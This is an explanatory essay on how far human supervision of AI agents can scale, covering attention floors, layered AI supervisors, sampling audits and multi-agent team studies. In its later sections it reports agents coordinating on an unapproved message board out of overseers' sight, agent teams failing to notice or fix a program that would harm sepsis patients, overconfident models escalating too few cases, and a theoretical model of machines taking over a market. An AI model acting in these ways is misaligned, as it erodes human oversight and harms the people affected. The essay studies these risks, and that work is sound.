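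People at Anthropic are clearly not reading everything their agents write, since that would take even non-technical employees half the working week. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) estimates that employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier. The estimate is rough because it comes from summaries of chats. If it is right, each hour of an agent's work gets a little over two minutes of human management. At that rate, a person who did nothing else could keep about 27 agents running.

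Those 27 agents would not necessarily be well supervised. Reassuringly, Wilmers and colleagues found no difference between agents' code and people's code in how often somebody later deleted or reversed it. But this measure counts only the mistakes that somebody found, and hurried reviewers find fewer. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the findings. Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing when the company was expected to list on the stock market soon.

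To test this properly, researchers would plant known mistakes in agents' work and measure how many of those mistakes people catch when each person supervises two, five, ten or twenty agents. The missile experiment comes closer to this than any of the data on coding agents, because it compared people's performance with different numbers of missiles. The number of agents a person runs is only an upper limit on the number they supervise well.

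Output is also an imperfect measure of how many agents one person can attend to. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms, which found that coding agents greatly increased the amount of code developers wrote but not the amount of software firms released. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, identifies human review as the next bottleneck. If that is right, many of the extra agents only added to the code waiting for review.

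Google DeepMind's experience also suggests that agents still need people for most of their work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code by October 2026, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If each of those changes takes the same amount of human time as before, the same staff can handle only about 14% more changes when the other 12% need no one. A larger gain requires people to spend less time on each change they work on. The 88% figure counts a change the same way whether a person contributed one sentence or a week of work.

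## Whether AI decision support widens a manager's span

A manager could direct more subordinates, human or AI, if each took less of the manager's time. Decision support is AI that summarizes, sorts, drafts or recommends for a manager, who still decides. It could shorten much of a manager's work, but probably not all of it.

Widening managers' spans from 8 people to 33 would enlarge the fleet of tools by only about 11%, while the same increase in the number of tools each front-line worker directs would enlarge it about fourfold.

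### Where a manager's time goes

A manager with a 40-hour week and eight subordinates can give each of them five hours. The table divides those five hours among five kinds of work. The minutes are invented, but the division shows where AI could help.

| Work | Minutes per subordinate per week | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 90 | Summarize reports, messages and records |
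| Routing requests | 72 | Sort them and send them to the right person |
| Checking work | 90 | Run tests and flag likely mistakes |
| Judging | 36 | Set out the options and recommend one |
| Answering for the result | 12 | Draft an explanation |

If AI took over all the gathering and routing, each subordinate would still need 138 minutes of the manager's time a week, and the span would rise from 8 to 17. Better summaries could not raise the span further. If AI also halved the checking, the span would reach about 26. The manager could have 50 subordinates only if AI removed the checking altogether.

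Gathering and routing are probably the easiest tasks to hand over to AI, although the manager may not notice what a summary leaves out. How much AI can shorten checking depends on the work, as does the review fraction for agents. Judging is harder to shorten, because a manager who accepts every recommendation without thinking is no longer deciding anything. AI cannot be held accountable for the result, because nobody can fire or sue it.

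AI tools that subordinates use can also save a manager time. According to the American Association for Physician Leadership, a study found that programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, asked managers and peers for help less often than programmers without such tools.

But AI also creates work for managers. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Adoption Is Overloading Your Middle Managers* describes teams in which AI let junior staff and partners move on to more valuable work. Their managers kept all their old duties and also had to oversee the AI, coach people in using it and control the quality of its output. AI shortened some rows of the table and lengthened others.

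### The attention floor

Farach turns this into a model by splitting the time each subordinate needs into a part that AI can shrink and a part that it cannot. The second part is the attention floor, f. If c₀ is the share of a manager's time that each subordinate uses without AI, the share with AI is

c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK),

where K is the amount of coordinating AI the firm has and γ is how effective it is. The largest possible span is still 1/c. As K grows, the fraction shrinks toward zero, c falls toward f, and the span rises toward 1/f but never passes it.

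This example starts with c₀ = 0.125, which gives a span of 8, and a floor of f = 0.02, or 48 minutes a week. Both values come from the invented time budget, assuming AI can eventually do everything except judge and answer for the result. When γK is 9, AI has cut the compressible time to a tenth of its starting value, so c is 0.0305 and the span is about 33. The table compares this case with no floor and with a floor three times as high.

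| Compressible time that remains | No floor | f = 0.02 | f = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Half | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| A tenth | 80 | 33 | 15 |
| A hundredth | 800 | 48 | 16 |
| None | No limit | 50 | 17 |

With f = 0.02, the first tenfold improvement in AI adds 25 subordinates to a manager's span, and the second adds only 15. After that, the span can't widen much further unless the floor, f, is lowered. Even so, a span of 33 would let a firm reach 10,000 people through three layers instead of five, which would reduce delay and control loss.

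The model may overestimate spans below the ceiling because it assumes that subordinates' need for help stays the same. In Garicano's model, firms respond to faster help by training workers less, so workers ask more questions, which take up most of the time saved.

The formula also gives only the largest team a manager can coordinate, which is not necessarily the best one. In Farach's model, a team of n people does as much as n/(1 + cn) people would if they needed no coordination. Eight people therefore do the work of four without AI and of 6.4 when c falls to 0.0305. If the firm instead gives the manager 33 people, they do the work of about 16, and each is no more productive than before. Decision support therefore widens the manager's span only if the firm uses it to enlarge the team rather than to make the existing team more productive.

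### Costs per subordinate and costs per project

The floor limits the span because a manager has to spend that time again on every additional subordinate. A fixed duty, such as planning a project, takes the same share F of the manager's week however many people work on it, so the span is (1 − F)/c. A manager who spends one day a week on planning starts with a span of 6.4 instead of 8, and with f = 0.02 the ceiling is 40 instead of 50. But with no floor, the span still grows without limit as c falls, because the other four days can be divided among more and more people.

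It therefore matters whether the number of important decisions depends on the number of subordinates or the number of projects. Ten agents writing parts of one program may need a single decision about whether to release it, while ten agents each negotiating with a different supplier probably need ten.

Farach counts a decision toward the floor only if the choice has serious consequences and nobody can cheaply try the alternatives first. In a newsroom, AI can write routine news, but the editor still decides whether to publish a disputed story. Where a firm can try several options at once and keep the best, computing power replaces judgment. The people steering the Navier–Stokes run did this when they had agents work on both possible answers. Cheaper AI can thus lower the floor itself, unless the trials are irreversible, too slow or still too expensive.

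Nobody has measured f. Farach assumes it and says the numerical examples, which use c₀ = 0.3 and common floors of 0.06 and 0.12, are not evidence about firms. The nearest evidence is a benchmark by Pan and colleagues (2026), which tests AI models on choosing between directions in software and research projects. The models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but 21.0% when it would emerge only after much more work.

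This evidence suggests that some consequential decisions are still very hard for AI. It does not show how long people take to make the same decisions, or whether they make them better. The difficulty may not last, since extra training raised one model's accuracy on software choices by 17.9 percentage points.

Farach leaves open whether the formula holds for AI agents, and an agent's benchmark score does not measure how much of a supervisor's attention the agent needs. If the formula does hold, with the same floor of 0.02, a person who can direct ten agents today could direct about 36 once AI had cut the compressible time to a tenth of its current level.

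Floors also affect which managers end up with the largest teams. Suppose AI has cut one manager's compressible time by 90% and another's by only 50%, because the first is better at using it. If both have a floor of 0.02, their spans are 33 and 14, but the gap eventually closes because both spans approach 50. If one manager's floor is half as high, that manager's ceiling is 100 and the gap is permanent. Farach assumes that managers receive a fixed share of their team's output, so under the paper's baseline values this manager would end up earning about 57% more. In the long run, making good decisions quickly would then matter more than adopting AI early.

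### Technology and the shape of firms

Earlier technology had different effects depending on what it made easier. *The distinct effects of information technology and communication technology on firm organization* (Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2014) compared manufacturers that used different systems. According to the summary in *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* (Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam, 2026), companies with information technology, such as software for planning production, gave workers more autonomy and plant managers more direct reports, while companies with communication technology, such as internal networks, gave workers less autonomy.

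This fits Garicano's prediction that easier access to knowledge makes workers more independent, while easier communication makes them rely more on managers. But the data come from a comparison of different companies at one point in time, and companies that already trusted their workers may have bought different software. An AI assistant can both answer a worker's question and pass it to a manager, so these findings don't show whether AI will make workers more independent or more reliant on managers.

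Gulati and colleagues distinguish instead between tools that help managers supervise and tools that help colleagues sort things out among themselves. Both should let a firm have fewer managers, but only the tools for colleagues should also reliably move decisions down to workers, because they leave less for a manager to decide.

They used job advertisements and online career profiles from 3,017 US public companies between 2010 and 2019 to study Jira, Smartsheet and Clarizen, which let team members plan tasks and see each other's progress. Among 1,563 matched firms, managers' share of employees fell by 3.2%, or about 0.8 percentage points, in those that adopted the tools. The share fell because other staff grew much faster, not because adopters ended up with fewer managers. Adopters' job advertisements also put more emphasis on working independently and cooperating with colleagues.

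If everyone has one boss and the count includes every manager, a 3.2% fall in managers' share raises the average number of direct reports by 3.3%, for example from 8 to 8.3. Even that overstates what the study shows, because its main measure leaves out first-line supervisors. The tools also may not have caused the fall, since firms chose whether to adopt them.

Gulati and colleagues did not set out to test decision support tools for managers. As a check on their method, they looked at Tableau, a program that turns data into charts, and found no effect on managers' share. Managers use such charts for monitoring, so this weakly suggests that better information alone does not let firms operate with fewer managers.

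*Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2023) combines résumés with job advertisements from US firms. As firms invest in AI, their share of junior employees rises and their shares of middle managers and senior staff fall. Their workforces also become more educated and more specialized in technical fields. This could mean that managers can handle more juniors, or that firms building AI hire many young engineers.

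Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, use job moves recorded in résumés to infer the number of hierarchical layers in more than 3,100 US public companies between 2016 and 2023. If people usually go from one job to another but rarely back, the second job ranks higher, and jobs with frequent moves in both directions belong to the same layer. The average firm has ten layers.

Ewens and Giroud test AI on 1,491 of these firms and measure adoption by the AI skills that firms ask for in job advertisements. When AI's share of a firm's advertisements rises by ten percentage points, the firm has about 6% fewer layers, or 0.6 of a layer for an average firm. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and they describe the tests as under-powered, partly because the number of layers in a firm rarely changes much.

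These layers are not quite levels of management. The most common job titles in firms' top layers include software engineer and data engineer, and many people with those titles manage nobody. The average firm in the data has about 7,500 employees, so if ten layers were all levels of management, each manager would have fewer than three direct reports, far below what surveys find. A firm could therefore lose a layer by merging two grades of engineer without changing anyone's boss.

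Neither study measures whether managers themselves use AI. A firm can advertise for machine-learning engineers even if its managers don't use AI, so the studies offer at best indirect evidence about decision support.

### How many people report to each manager

Surveys count direct reports, so they come closer to measuring spans. The average US manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024, according to Gallup figures in HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026). The 2025 average is 50% higher than the 2013 average, which implies about 8 direct reports in 2013. About 70% of the increase since 2013 had happened by 2024, so the latest jump continues an older trend.

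Gallup finds that the median manager's team has stayed at five to six people. Most managers (66%) manage fewer than ten people, and only 13% manage 25 or more. Allwork.Space (2026) attributes the rise in the average mainly to these very large teams.

The number of managers an economy needs depends more on the average span than on the median. Raising the average from 10.9 reports to 12.1 lowers managers' share of the workforce from about 9.2% to 8.3%, which frees just under 1% of workers for front-line work.

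Of every 100 managers, the 13 with at least 25 reports each manage at least 325 of the 1,210 subordinates, or more than a quarter. If decision support has widened spans, these large teams are the place to look for the effect. But they may be in call centers or warehouses, where the work is repetitive and managers had wide spans long before AI.

### Flatter firms and effective spans

A manager's effective span is the number of people they can supervise to a given standard. The number of direct reports can rise without an increase in effective span.

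A firm might widen its managers' spans simply to save money. Around 41% of employees say their companies trimmed management layers in 2025, according to a Korn Ferry survey reported in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026). If cuts raise a manager's span from 8 to 12, a 40-hour week allows three hours and 20 minutes for each subordinate instead of five hours. That may be enough with good decision support, but otherwise each subordinate loses a third of their supervision, and the organization chart looks the same in both cases.

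A firm might also change people's titles but not their work. Suppose eight supervisors each have eight subordinates, and the firm takes the title away from four of them. The remaining four supervisors have 68 people between them, so the average span rises from 8 to 17. The four former supervisors may well keep answering the same questions from the same colleagues.

Managers who use AI might also supervise less carefully, perhaps because they trust its summaries too much. The table shows how these explanations differ.

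| What happened | Direct reports per manager | Manager's time per subordinate | Quality of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shortened the manager's work | Up | Down | Same |
| The firm cut managers to save money | Up | Down | Worse |
| The firm took away supervisors' titles | Up | Down on paper, but former supervisors fill in | About the same |
| Managers relied on AI and checked less | Up | Down | Worse |

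All four make a firm flatter, so we cannot tell them apart by counting layers or direct reports. Even with records of managers' time, researchers would need a measure of quality, such as how many mistakes get past managers before and after the change, to distinguish good decision support from neglect.

Opinion surveys give some reason to suspect that managers are overloaded. In a Gartner survey cited by Fortune (2026), 75% of human resources leaders believed that managers were already overwhelmed by their growing responsibilities. These beliefs do not show that supervision has become worse. In a Gallup analysis of more than 200,000 teams, the effect of team size on employees' engagement depended strongly on how good the manager was, so some managers with large teams may be coping well.

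Farach suggests testing the floor more directly by checking whether the time managers spend per subordinate reviewing important decisions stays constant as AI takes over routine work. Researchers would have to define which decisions count as important before they look at spans. Otherwise they could explain any limit afterwards by saying the remaining work must have needed judgment.

### When AI becomes a colleague

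A manager's sense of responsibility may affect how carefully they check work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues tested this by planting mistakes in documents and changing only who had supposedly written them.

In a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% said their organization listed AI agents on its organization or workflow charts. Of all those surveyed, 813 then completed an experiment and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents. One group read that an AI tool had written the drafts, another that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that the author was Alex, a human employee.

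The label had no statistically significant effect on the main outcomes across all managers, but it had a considerable effect among managers whose organizations already had AI agents on their org charts.

| Managers with AI agents on their charts | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Planted mistakes caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer when doing so could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
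| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | 42% |

The accuracy score, which combines the share of mistakes that managers caught with the share of their objections that were correct, fell by 16%. The managers also gave the AI system about eight percentage points more of the responsibility. The human label did not have the same effects, so managers were not just trusting a subordinate.

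The result needs replication. If the same 23% of participants had AI agents on their charts, only about 60 of them saw each label. Organizations also choose whether to put AI on their charts, and those that do are larger and more enthusiastic about AI. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern, but another difference between the organizations might.

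Asking for another reviewer was often sensible, because managers who saw the AI tool label had also missed most of the mistakes. But a second review takes another person's time. A manager who checks less and passes more work to colleagues may seem to have a wider span while the firm saves little or no attention.

Even with few documents to check, managers in the experiment who believed they were reviewing an AI tool's work caught only about 41% of the mistakes across all organizations, with an average of four minutes per document. Wiles and colleagues did not vary the number of documents, so they cannot say how much worse managers would do with more subordinates.

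They recommend that firms name a person responsible for each AI agent and set minimum standards of review for important decisions. A standard that requires a minimum amount of time for each agent also creates an attention floor by rule. A firm that required at least 48 minutes of human review per agent each week would limit every supervisor to 50 agents, however good its decision support became.

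## Layers of AI between people and tools

A firm can also put AI supervisors between its people and its tools. AI supervisors use computing power rather than human time, so a firm can add as many as it can pay for.

### How filtering multiplies human reach

Suppose a fleet of 10,000 agents does a million tasks a day, and 10% of them raise exceptions. If each of these 100,000 cases takes a person five minutes, the firm needs about 1,040 people working eight-hour days, or roughly one for every ten agents.

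Now the firm adds a layer of AI supervisors that settle 90% of the cases they receive and pass the rest to people, who see only 10,000 cases a day. A second layer that does the same cuts this to 1,000 cases, which about ten people can handle. Together, the two layers raise the tool span from about 10 to nearly 1,000.

A layer of AI supervisors helps only if the supervisors can settle cases that the agents below them could not. In Ide and Talamàs's model, no firm uses AI to help AI, because all AI agents have the same knowledge. A real firm can have a cheap model handle cases first and a more capable one supervise it, or give the supervisors more time and information.

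AI supervisors also make mistakes. Suppose each layer wrongly closes 2% of the cases it receives, for example by approving a payment it should have stopped. The lower layer then wrongly closes 2,000 cases and the upper layer 200. No person sees these 2,200 cases, which outnumber all the cases that people do see.

| AI layers | Cases people see each day | People needed | Bad cases that AI closes unseen |
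|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1,042 | 0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 104 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10 | 2,200 |
| 3 | 100 | 1 | 2,220 |

(Because of queues, a firm that wanted its people busy only 70% of the time would need about 40% more of them.)

The lowest layer causes most of the wrong closures because it receives the most cases. Adding more layers would raise the total only slightly, and never above about 2,222. If the lowest layer wrongly closed 0.2% of its cases instead of 2%, the total with two layers would fall from 2,200 to about 400. The same improvement in the upper layer would prevent only 180 wrong closures. Exceptions differ in this way from instructions, where control loss near the top does the most harm.

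The upper layer does not correct cases that the lower layer wrongly closes, because it receives only the cases that the lower layer passes up. Neither layer receives the 900,000 tasks that raised no exception. If the agents made unnoticed mistakes in 0.5% of those tasks, that would add 4,500 bad results a day.

### What random checks can find

People can look for these mistakes by checking a random sample of the work. If a certain kind of error occurs in a share p of tasks, the chance that n random checks include at least one example is

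1 − (1 − p)^n.

To have a 95% chance of catching an error that occurs in a fraction p of tasks, reviewers have to check about 3/p tasks. An error that occurs in 0.2% of tasks therefore takes about 1,500 checks, whether the fleet does a million tasks or a billion. At five minutes each, those checks would take 16 people about a day.

One example may be enough for the firm to start looking for the cause and correct it across the fleet. The error will keep spoiling 2,000 tasks a day until the firm corrects it.

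Sampling helps where errors are common. In the two-layer example, AI closes 99,000 cases a day and gets 2,200 of them wrong, or one in 45. One person could randomly check about 135 closed cases in a day and a half, which gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong closure.

These numbers hold only if the reviewer recognizes every error. In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, managers who believed they were reviewing an AI tool's work caught only about 41% of the planted mistakes. At that rate, finding the error that occurs in 0.2% of tasks would take about 3,650 checks instead of 1,500.

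Rare errors are much harder to find. An error that occurs once in ten million tasks takes about 30 million checks to find, so the firm would have to check everything its fleet did in a month. At five minutes each, the checks would take one person about 1,250 working years.

A rare error may matter as much as a common one. If an error in 0.2% of tasks costs $100 each time, it adds 20 cents to the average cost of a task. An error that occurs once in ten million tasks and costs $2 million also adds 20 cents, but finding it takes 20,000 times as many checks. Audits therefore scale very well for common faults but fail for rare disasters. A firm has to prevent those disasters by restricting what its agents can do, or by testing them on dangerous situations it has thought of in advance.

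### Human verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that human checking becomes the scarce input once AI makes the work itself cheap. In their model, a firm can safely hand a task to AI if the AI can do it for less than a person would charge and a person can check the result for less than the firm is willing to spend on checking.

More computing power makes it cheaper to do the work, but the cost of checking depends on people:

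cost of checking = wage × time until the outcome is clear / experience.

A programmer learns within seconds whether a program compiles, while an investor in new companies may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Experienced people can often judge a result without waiting, which lowers the cost of checking, but they also charge more. If an expert has four times as much experience as a colleague and earns eight times as much, each of the expert's checks costs twice as much.

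The dangerous tasks are those that AI can do cheaply but people cannot afford to check. Firms may hand these over anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm. Catalini and colleagues calculate the amount of wasteful or harmful AI work as

(1 − alignment) × (1 − share of work that people can check) × amount of AI work,

where alignment runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely agents pursue what people want.

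Suppose a firm has 10,000 agents, people can check the work of 6,000, and alignment is 0.9. The harmful work then equals that of 400 agents. If the fleet grows tenfold to 100,000 while people can still check only 6,000, the harmful work grows more than twentyfold, to that of 9,400 agents.

The formula is a useful way to organize the problem, but nobody has measured its parts. It also treats checked work as safe, although people miss many mistakes. It counts an expert's wage for the whole time until an outcome is clear, even though the expert can do other work while waiting. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the expert remains liable throughout, but being liable for a decision surely costs less than working on it full-time for years.

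### When AI checks AI

If human checking is too expensive, a firm can have AI do it instead, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence. An AI checker trained the same way as the agents may miss the same mistakes. The firm will record more of its work as checked, even though the share that is good may be falling.

Suppose the firm in the filtering example has a second AI system recheck everything the lower layer closes. If the second system catches 90% of wrong closures, only 200 of the 2,000 should remain. But if half of the 2,000 come from a blind spot both systems share, the second system will miss all 1,000 of those and 100 of the rest, leaving 1,100. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot could not bring the total below 1,000.

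A firm can reduce this problem by checking work with models from different lineages, as Catalini and colleagues recommend, because different models are less likely to fail in the same places. If this cut the shared errors from half of the wrong closures to a tenth, about 380 wrong closures would remain instead of 1,100. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they probably still share some blind spots.

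Better records would help people check more work themselves. A tamper-proof log could show which model did a task, which data and tools it used, and who approved it. Someone could then look up whether an agent had permission to see a patient's file instead of reconstructing what happened. In Catalini and colleagues' model, such records make some tasks cheap enough to check that firms can safely hand them over to AI. Strict liability has a similar effect because it makes firms willing to spend more on checking.

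Logs and varied checkers are easiest to introduce when one firm controls all the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that agents from different organizations can together cause failures that no single organization's controls can address. A firm can log everything its purchasing agent does and still know very little about the supplier's agent.

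### What happens in teams of agents

AI supervisors will only hear about problems that agents notice and report. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents in a team notice and report problems as well as an agent working alone. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

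A single agent wrote some of the programs, and a team of one AI manager and eight AI programmers wrote others. The manager split the work into eight parts, one for each programmer. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. On a test with 28 sepsis patients, the team's programs missed 16 or 17 more of them.

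More capable models do not reliably close this gap. On a different task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix it once they knew. These three differences statistically account for 84% of the gap, but they explain the results for news recommendations less well.

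The gap in the sepsis task remained when agents reviewed each other's work, when dedicated reviewers approved each part, and when programmers had to report any safety concern to the AI manager, all measures that a firm might naturally try. The last measure is the same as passing exceptions to an AI supervisor. It does not help if each agent looks only at its own part of the program, because then nobody discovers the problem.

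The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for the whole team and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the complete program, with authority to change any part of it. In a separate set of consulting tasks, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation also helped. These results suggest that, in addition to layers that handle only exceptions, a firm should have someone, human or AI, who examines the finished work.

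The study has limits. All the agents were Claude models, and an AI model judged from transcripts whether the agents had tested the program or ignored a problem. The two goals conflicted, so a team that caught fewer sepsis cases had made a worse choice about safety but had also saved money.

Other research on how supervision affects errors has had mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of small team in 260 configurations and estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused. The measure was 17.2 for teams whose agents worked separately, 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator, and 1 for a single agent.

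Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, so those figures do not mean that teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The measure of extra work also did not predict performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams.

The kind of task mattered more. Centrally coordinated teams did 81% better than single agents on financial analysis, where agents could study different sources at the same time. They did 50% worse on Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depends on the last. One team assigned an agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the item, although a single agent could do this in three steps. The models tested date from 2025 and are well behind today's, so the exact numbers have probably changed.

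An agent that receives another agent's work may pass on a mistake, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one (*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Adding layers therefore does not necessarily reduce errors. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) describes the direct evidence on AI managers as contradictory.

When mistakes do spread, they can be hard to trace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs and finds a median of five steps between the origin of an error and its first visible symptom. The agents gave a wrong answer in 72 of the runs and no answer in the other 23. A wrong answer is harder for a supervisor to spot than a missing one, because it may look like finished work. In one of the systems studied, a fifth of the failures began when the AI manager gave its team the wrong task.

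Agents may also communicate where no supervisor is looking. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents had coordinated on an unapproved message board.

### Whether models pass up the right cases

Even an agent that notices a difficulty has to decide whether it is worth a person's time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule for this. An agent should pass up a case if its chance of being right is below

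1 − cost of asking / cost of a mistake.

If five minutes of a person's time costs $6 and a mistake costs $24, the agent should refer a case to a person whenever its own answer is less than 75% likely to be right. If a mistake costs $600, the threshold rises to 99%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan or remove a comment. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then asked whether it would act or escalate the case to a person. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when the accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. On the fitted trend, two other models would escalate more than half of their cases even at 100% accuracy.

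These differences could greatly affect human workloads. Suppose a layer receives 100,000 cases, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. A model that strictly followed a threshold of 53% would escalate 6,000 cases, while one with a threshold of 91% would escalate 82,000. A firm that replaced one model with another from the same company could therefore leave its people with almost 14 times as many cases to handle.

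When models had to estimate their own accuracy, they were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and situation that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju examined. An overconfident supervisor escalates too few cases, which may be mistaken for efficiency.

Better instructions help models choose between acting and asking. When a mistake carried four times the penalty of asking, GPT-5-mini chose correctly 65% of the time, and 87% when it was told the penalties explicitly and had more time to reason. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 62% to 79% with both changes but hardly at all with either one alone.

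Extra training brought Qwen3.5-9B to almost 100%, even on a kind of decision that was not in its training data. But it was still given the likely accuracy for each case, so it had mainly learned to compare two costs. Without that information, it made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. In real work, an agent usually has to estimate its own chance of being right, which is the harder part. None of the eight models is close to the current frontier, so newer ones may well do better.

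### Whether people still direct the work

In the filtering example, ten people see 1,000 of the day's million tasks, all chosen by AI. Whether those people still direct the work depends partly on which of the three meanings of human direction is used. They don't approve every action, but they might still set goals and handle exceptions.

Catalini and colleagues think people can stay in charge. They expect firms to have, roughly, people at one end who decide what the agents should achieve and experts at the other who check the results and accept liability for them. These people do not need to understand how an agent reached a result as long as they can check the result itself, as with a mathematical proof.

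Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are much more pessimistic. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that overseeing AI agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. People who approve one request after another stop reading carefully, and people who rarely need to step in lose track of what the system is doing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already observed in 1983 that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

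Filtering should reduce the fatigue, because people receive far fewer requests. But it probably makes the loss of understanding worse, since people learn little about ordinary work from the few cases they see. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues review comes from older automation, chatbots, and programmers who each supervise their own agents, so it applies only indirectly to people above several layers of AI.

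Both sides worry about where future experts will come from. In Garicano's model, specialists lose nothing by never learning to solve easy problems. Catalini and colleagues assume instead that people gain experience by doing routine work. In their model, if AI takes over 90% of that work and people get no other practice, the stock of human experience eventually falls by 90%. They suggest that people practice on simulated cases. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognize fatigue and protect time for them to use their skills.

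Aguirre's standard, under which people do not delegate key decisions, requires somebody to separate the key decisions from the routine ones. If AI supervisors do this using their own judgment, people have delegated the choice of which decisions to make themselves. People keep more control if they write the rules for which cases must reach them and also check a random sample of the cases the AI has closed. The ten people in the example could do 135 such checks a day for about 13% more work. They would very probably find a wrong closure on the first day but would almost certainly miss an error that occurs once in ten million tasks.

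## From the limits of a firm to the limits of an economy

Queues, delays and control loss may limit how many tools one firm can direct, but an economy can always have more firms. If a bakery chain cannot manage more than 500 shops, another chain can open the next 500, and nobody has to manage both. A limit on the size of firms therefore does not necessarily limit the size of the economy.

### What markets can coordinate

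The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm grows as long as directing work internally costs less than buying it from somebody else. Buying also has costs, because someone has to find out prices and negotiate and enforce contracts. Once adding another layer of managers would cost more than buying the work, the firm stops growing and buys the rest.

Friedrich Hayek explained in 1945 how these separate firms can coordinate through prices. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why it became scarce. No manager has to collect the information or send out instructions.

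An economy of AI tools would not need a single hierarchy either. At a span of control of 8, an instruction has to pass through seven layers to reach a million people, but only if they all work on the same plan. Firms that trade with each other don't need the upper layers, so they avoid the delays and distortions those layers cause.

Trade does not create more human time, however. If every tool needs some human attention, someone has to provide it, whether they work for the tool's owner, a supplier or a contractor. Ten thousand people with ten tools each can direct 100,000 tools, whether they run 10,000 separate businesses or form the front line of one. At most, markets could make managers unnecessary. With a span of 8, this would increase the number of tools by 14%, because the former managers could direct tools too.

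Markets can also move supervisors' attention to where it is worth most. If an hour of supervision adds $100 to one firm's output and $300 to another's, the second firm can outbid the first for that hour. Moving the hour to the second firm raises total output by $200 without anyone working longer.

All this assumes that prices reflect what people want. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that AI agents that shop on people's behalf will sometimes misjudge their preferences. In a large market, these mistakes hardly matter if they are independent and cancel out on average. But if many agents share a bias, such as a preference for one online marketplace, prices no longer reflect what people want most.

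Hadfield and Koh also describe a more extreme model, by Ely and Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines multiply faster than they should, and because buyers cannot perfectly tell them apart from the others, they eventually take over and human consumption falls to zero. This is a theoretical possibility, not a forecast, but it shows that a market can replace a common manager without keeping people in charge.

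### A softer limit on managers

Economists who study the size of firms often use a gentler limit than a fixed number of subordinates. Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, assumes that people differ in their talent for managing and works out who becomes a manager and how many resources each manager gets. Guner, Ventura and Xu (2008), in *Macroeconomic implications of size-dependent policies*, use a version of this model. Without capital, a firm's output in their version is

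output = A × z^(1 − γ) × n^γ,

where z is the manager's talent, n is the number of workers and A is the level of technology, which is the same for every firm. The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the γ in Farach's model. Because it is below 1, doubling the workforce less than doubles output.

Managers hire until the next worker would add less than their wage. People choose to manage if their profit would exceed a worker's wage, so those above a certain level of talent run firms and the rest work for them. Workers receive a share γ of output and the manager keeps the rest. The least talented manager earns as much as a worker and therefore has γ/(1 − γ) workers. This is between five and six when γ = 0.85, and 19 when γ = 0.95. As γ approaches 1, the most talented person ends up employing everyone else.

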